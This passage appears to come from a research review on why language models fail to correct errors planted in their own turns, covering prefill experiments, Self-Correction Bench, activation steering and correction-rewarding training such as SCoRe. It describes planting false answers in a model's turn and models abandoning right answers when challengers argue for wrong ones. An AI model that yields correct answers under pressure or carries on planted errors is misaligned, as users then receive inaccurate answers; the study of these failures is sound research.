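If models treat some errors planted in their turns as someone else's, experiments that rely on such errors may underestimate how strongly models hold to their real ones. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted answers that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When they asked, it identified between 9% and 35% of them as foreign and never disowned an answer it had actually written. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. Writing style mainly affected whether models reported the text as foreign, while a conflict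 with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

### Is there a drive to be consistent?

Kumaran and colleagues write that their results support "a drive for self-consistency". Later in the paper, they suggest a different explanation, which is that visible answers serve as stand-ins for the evidence that produced them. A model with a drive for self-consistency would favour agreement with its past statements at the expense of accuracy. If it instead uses its answers as stand-ins for evidence, it aims for accuracy but gives those answers too much weight.

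The best argument for a drive is that the effect is specific to the model's own work. It disappeared when Gemma took the answer to be another model's, and GPT-5's lenient ratings were for its own code. The effect also seems to depend on choice, as it does in people. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o shows humanlike consistency that varies with whether it had a free choice. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that AI agents favoured their earlier choices more when they perceived themselves to be in control. The boost to Gemma's confidence was also larger than double counting can explain, so something more than a simple mistake about evidence may be involved.

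Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed that people change their attitudes to fit their past actions because the conflict between them is uncomfortable. Daryl Bem later replied that no discomfort is needed, since people may infer their attitudes from what they have done, much as an observer would. Bem's account also explains why choice matters, because an essay someone chose to write is better evidence of their views than one they were told to write. The findings about free choice therefore fit the idea that models treat their own words as evidence, and they can't show that a model has a drive to be consistent.

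A model could also favour its own answers without any drive to be consistent. People in conversations usually stand by what they have said and feel less bound by what others have said. A model that has learned this pattern from human writing would continue its own side of a conversation in the same way. It would treat its own answers differently from other people's, as the consistency-seeking explanation requires, but because it was continuing the transcript as a person would. This makes the two explanations harder to separate here than their definitions suggest.

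A model with a drive to favour its own answers might also avoid looking something up when the result could prove it wrong, or discount evidence against an answer it could see. Gemma instead gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. Kumaran and colleagues also found no sign that the model gave agreeing advice special treatment, but this is weak evidence against a drive. When the answer was hidden, the model couldn't tell that the advice agreed with it, and when the answer was visible, its confidence was usually too high to rise much further.

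On balance, the experiments give good reason to think that models favour answers they take to be their own, but little reason to call this a drive. A more direct test would show a model its first answer and tell it truthfully that the software had picked that answer at random. The answer would then be worthless as evidence, so a model that only overestimates its own reliability should ignore it. If the model still became more confident in it, that would be much harder to explain without some kind of attachment to what it had said.

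## Does training teach models not to correct themselves?

According to the training explanation, models rarely correct themselves because they have had little practice at it. If nearly all the example answers in post-training are right throughout, a model learns how to write good answers but not what to do after a mistake. Researchers can test this explanation by adding corrections to the training data or rewarding them. If the explanation is right, errors should persist less, even if the model learns no new facts or mathematics.

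### Exposure bias

The idea is older than chat assistants. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) used the term exposure bias for a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model predicts each word of a human text from the human's earlier words, even where it would have chosen different ones. When it generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words instead. One bad word can therefore put the model in a situation it never encountered in training, where it is more likely to choose another.

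Their remedy was to train the model on its own output. After ordinary training, the model wrote the last two or three words of each sentence and received a reward based on how closely the result matched a human reference. The researchers then gradually moved the starting point earlier until the model wrote the whole sentence.

They compared this with a simpler method, which mixes the model's words into the input but still trains the model to predict the next word of the human text. This can teach the model to write nonsense. If the human wrote "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the model has to learn to write "walk" again. The table shows how closely the results matched the human references (higher is better).

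| Task | Ordinary training | Own words mixed in | Own words and a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

The method with the reward did best on all three tasks, but it trained the model directly on the score used in the test, so practice with its own words may explain only part of the gain. On summaries, mixing the model's own words into training without the reward made the score slightly worse.

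Researchers later disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gave language models long openings, some shuffled or random, and found that the models still wrote text of reasonable quality. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues found that errors accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, fails to show this. Neither result settles whether false claims persist. A model can return to fluent English after a scrambled opening and still not correct a false claim, because a false claim can be fluent too.

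Exposure bias is also a weaker explanation for today's models than for the small ones of 2015. Today's models learn from a huge amount of text that contains human mistakes and often their corrections. But their training data may include few examples of an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it in the same turn.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in the user's message and in their own turn. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model gave the correct answer, 2, when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was placed at the start of its own turn, it ended the turn without correcting it.

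The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 in very simple questions like this one, 1,313 that GPT-4.1 planted in solutions to school math problems, and 448 that language models had really made in math solutions. Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason before they reply. For each model and set, the self-correction blind spot is

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

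On the school problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot over all models and sets was 64.5%. The table shows average accuracy. Its last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after an error in the model's turn.

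| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School math | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real errors in math | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Results varied widely between models. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected more errors when the errors were in their own turn.

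Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. The models evidently could have corrected many of these errors but didn't. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, though, so the result can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

Part of the gap may also come from when models stop writing. A model always replies to a user's message, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, it can stop. Yang and Jia saw this in Llama 3.1, which stopped right after most of its wrong answers about politicians. Adding "Wait" makes stopping there very unlikely, so it gives the model a chance to correct itself as well as a hint that it should.

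### Corrections in the training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. Tsui's first evidence is a count of words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm". In five public datasets for training ordinary assistants, the median example contained none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

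These counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Reasoning models write much longer texts, and "but" often doesn't introduce a correction. The datasets may also differ from the data that Meta, Alibaba and other developers used for the 14 models.

The counts also don't show whether training discourages corrections or just leaves them out. The count would be low for a dataset without errors, which doesn't teach a model what to do after one, and also for a dataset full of uncorrected errors, which teaches the model to carry on. Tsui suggests a third possibility, that the people who write and rate example answers prefer polished ones, which would teach models to avoid visible corrections.

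A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B a little further (fine-tuned it) on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

| Errors | User's message: before | After | Model's turn: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 9% |
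| School math | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97% | 35% |
| Real errors in math | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 89% | 21% |

The prediction was that errors would persist less while the model's knowledge stayed the same. The best measure of ability here is accuracy on errors in the user's message, which fell by 10 to 12 points on two test sets and rose by 11 on the third. The falls alone would make the blind spot look smaller, but accuracy on errors in the model's own turn also rose by 21 to 48 points, so most of the improvement is real. Over 98% of the training examples were about subjects other than mathematics, so the training is very unlikely to have worked by teaching the model math.

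The examples could have taught the model to keep writing rather than to correct itself. To test this, Tsui also trained on the same data without the error-correction content, and concludes that this content accounts for a large share of the reduction. The comparison is imperfect because the remaining data still included text ruling out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is a kind of correction.

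### Is it the label or the position?

Moving an error from the model's turn to the user's changes both its label and its position. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but continues an unfinished reply after an error in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the benchmark can't separate the effects of label and position.

To see what differs inside the model, Tsui recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

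$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{model's turn}}-h^{(i)}_{\text{user's message}}\right).$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own turn should make it respond as if the error came from the user. When Tsui subtracted three times $d$, Llama's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, and adding a multiple of $d$ lowered accuracy to zero. Subtracting the same $d$, which was calculated only from school problems, also raised accuracy on the simple questions from 13.6% to 48.6%. When Tsui subtracted five times $d$, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if someone else had written its earlier text.

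So this internal difference affects whether the model corrects itself, although $d$ still combines label and position. "Wait" works in some other way, since it moved the activations along $d$ by less than a tenth of a unit.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to isolating the label's effect. They planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's thoughts, repeated it word for word under various labels, and then asked the model to check its reasoning. Without the repetition, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the error in math problems. When the claim was repeated and labeled as a stored memory, the model pointed out the error 86.7% of the time. In a control, repeating the claim in the same position but still as a thought raised the rate by only 6.7 points, compared with 46.7 points for the memory label, so position can't explain the difference.

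The effect is narrower than it looks from these numbers. Chen and colleagues used 30 problems per test, chosen because the model had failed to correct the error without an audit. They also counted only explicit objections, but models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and relabeling barely changed their final answers. An outside label doesn't always help much, either. Presenting the claim as a calculator's output raised Llama's rate on math by only 3.3 points.

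Chen and colleagues blame instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches models to follow requests. They argue that it rewards models for responding to other people's messages far more than for examining their own thoughts. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models, so their experiment doesn't test it.

### When the errors are the model's own

Planted errors can't show how many of a model's own mistakes it could correct, so Tsui collected errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. Tsui then showed each model its own errors in a user's message, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

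Even these few successes may have little to do with the label. The collection contains only errors that the model failed to correct, so a second attempt could not do worse. Tsui counts the model's accuracy in its own turn as zero by definition, so there is no second attempt in that position to compare with.

The figures are far below those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could reject 67% and 87% of their false supporting claims. Several differences between the studies help explain this:

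- Zhang and colleagues asked about one specific claim, such as whether 13 divides 9677. Tsui's models saw a whole flawed answer and had to find the error themselves.
- A "no" was enough to reject a false claim, while Tsui required the correct final answer.
- Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose false justifications are easy to check. Many of Tsui's errors come from competition mathematics, and without the two hardest sources the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors on one of the test sets, up from 6.1% to 9.9%.
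- GPT-4 was a much stronger model than the three that Tsui tested this way.

Both kinds of result can be true of the same model. Suppose a model rejects 80% of its false steps when someone asks about them directly, but notices only 30% of that 80% when they appear in a full solution. If it then solves a third of the problems where it has noticed a false step, it will correct 0.8 × 0.3 × ⅓, or 8%, of its errors.

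The low figure limits what the 64.5% means, though it doesn't refute the training explanation. The blind spot applies to errors that models can usually correct. These small models failed to correct most of the mistakes they actually made, even when the mistakes seemed to come from someone else.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way disturbances spread through a model. If $h_t$ is the model's internal state at step $t$, the effect of a small early change on the state at step $T$ is

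$$F_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of this matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Under repeated application, disturbances die out if $\rho$ is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the relative size of the disturbance it causes, $\kappa$, is greater than

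$$\kappa^{*}=\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

They estimate $\kappa$ for "Wait" at 0.243 and compare it with the threshold for $\rho = 0.95$, which is 0.026. But according to their own theory, a model with $\rho = 0.95$ has no blind spot to overcome. For Llama 3 8B, with an estimated $\rho$ of 1.31, the formula gives a threshold of −0.13, so any word would pass the test, as would adding no word at all. The paper itself calls the threshold vacuous for $\rho \ge 1$. The proof also first derives that $\kappa$ must be smaller than the threshold, but then concludes that it must be larger.

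The theory also treats an error in the user's message as a fixed token, but an error in the model's turn as a disturbance of the model's internal state. In a transformer, both errors are tokens in the context by the time the model processes them.

Ordinary text models had a $\rho$ between 1.08 and 1.42 and blind spots of 61% to 70%. Models that Petrova and Vejsiu class as trained by reinforcement learning had a $\rho$ between 0.74 and 0.91 and blind spots of 8% to 14%. The two groups differ in both respects, but this doesn't show that one difference causes the other. One model in the second group, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so the comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary for these lower values.

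### Practice with longer conversations

Post-training data may also give models too little practice at continuing a conversation. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TURNWISE* that public training recipes consist mostly of single questions and answers. They had a judge compare a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request on its own. If the conversation made no difference, each reply would win about half the time. The reply in the conversation won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 30.1% for an early version of Olmo 3 7B.

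Fine-tuning this version of Olmo on 10,000 more conversations raised its win rate to 42.9% but lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 66.7 to 61.4. Adding 20,000 conversations to a later stage, which trains on preferences between answers, worked better. The win rate rose from 35.0% to 44.2%, and the knowledge score stayed at 68.0.

The second result seems to fit the training explanation, which predicts improvement without a change in knowledge, but most of the gain came from extra chat data of any kind. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on the same conversations cut to a single turn, its win rate rose from 30.1% to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations.

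The test is also weak evidence of how models handle their own errors. The earlier replies in each conversation came from GPT-4, the final request made sense without them, and replacing them with weaker replies from GPT-3.5 hardly changed the scores. A model could do much better on this test and still build on its own mistakes.

### Rewarding corrections

Fine-tuning a model on corrections can fail to teach it to correct its own new mistakes, and tests with planted errors can't reveal this. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to review its own math solutions by fine-tuning it on pairs of wrong and right solutions. The model became better at correcting the wrong solutions they had collected but worse at correcting the new ones it wrote after fine-tuning.

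The same thing happened with programs. Fine-tuning Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs raised its success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But reviewing its own programs now lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas before the training it had raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Tsui's 76.0% reduction was measured on errors the model hadn't made itself, so it may not carry over to a model's own errors either.

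Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practices on its current mistakes. But rewarding a correct second answer didn't teach the model to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues prevented this with two stages of training, a method they call SCoRe. In the first stage, they rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there was still something to correct. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers and added a bonus to the reward for the second:

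$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The model gains by fixing a wrong answer, loses by making a right one wrong, and gets no bonus if both answers are right or both are wrong. The table shows the results on math, with the last two columns as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Right, then spoiled | Wrong, then fixed |
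|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After SCoRe, review raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong answers, either keeping them or replacing them with other wrong ones, compared with 90% before training. So on math, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, which is useful but does little to reduce persistence in errors.

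The results on programs were better. The share of wrong programs that the model fixed rose from 17% to 32%, and review raised its accuracy by 12.2 points. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether review was a good use of computing power. With 32 solutions per math problem, a majority vote among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points when half of the 32 were first attempts and half were corrections.

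Later work rewards different parts of the process. *Learning to Correct* (2026) trains models to try again after an outside checker marks an answer wrong, so it doesn't teach them to notice errors on their own. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains models to judge solutions, and reports that even small models then judge their own work much more accurately and get better at finding and correcting errors in their reasoning.

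Training a model to review its answers doesn't necessarily teach it how to respond to an argument. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) applied SCoRe to Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, then had other models challenge their answers. The trained models gave up right answers about as often as the originals. The original Gemma usually accepted the challenger's answer, right or wrong. It kept only 25.1% of its right answers when a challenger argued for a wrong one, and accepted 93.2% of valid corrections.

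Abbasloo and Cheng instead trained each model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge whether the argument was valid, and answer again. The reward penalized the model equally for giving up a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction. Compared with more conventional training, this lowered the rate at which models gave up right answers by 25.3 points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma, without making their first answers less accurate. The equal penalties matter because a model that learns only to keep its answers would also keep wrong ones.

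### How training could produce the other two effects

The training explanation may underlie both the transcript and consistency-seeking explanations. Those two describe what a model does with the text it reads, and the training explanation describes how the model learned to do that.

Models could learn from their training data to stay consistent with their earlier statements. Suppose that 99.9% of the statements in the assistant turns of a training set are true. For that data, it is reasonable for a model to learn to treat text in an assistant turn as true. This assumption fails when the model writes the turn itself, because its own statements are wrong much more often. Learning to treat assistant text as true would explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found models more confident in any option placed in the assistant's turn, including options they had never chosen.

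The tendency to continue a transcript also comes from training. If assistants in the data almost never correct themselves, a correction is an improbable continuation of an assistant turn. "Wait" makes a correction much more probable, so its success supports the transcript explanation at least as much as the training explanation.

The Qwen3 models use the same parameters with or without private reasoning, with only a slight difference in chat format. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an error in its own turn 89.4% of the time with reasoning and 4.5% of the time without it. Adding "Wait" in the mode without reasoning raised the rate to 79.3%. The model had learned to correct errors, but apparently only as part of transcripts that include private reasoning.

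In a broad sense, everything a model does comes from its training, and no experiment could disprove that. A shortage of corrections in post-training is a narrower explanation, but it doesn't account for all persistent errors. Reasoning models' training includes a great many corrections, yet these models still lose accuracy in sharded conversations and when given wrong solutions.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on conversations with the same errors and corrections. In the first copy's training data, the assistant would correct itself, and in the second's, the user would point out the error. Both copies would learn the same facts, but if practice at self-correction matters, the first should correct more of its own new mistakes.
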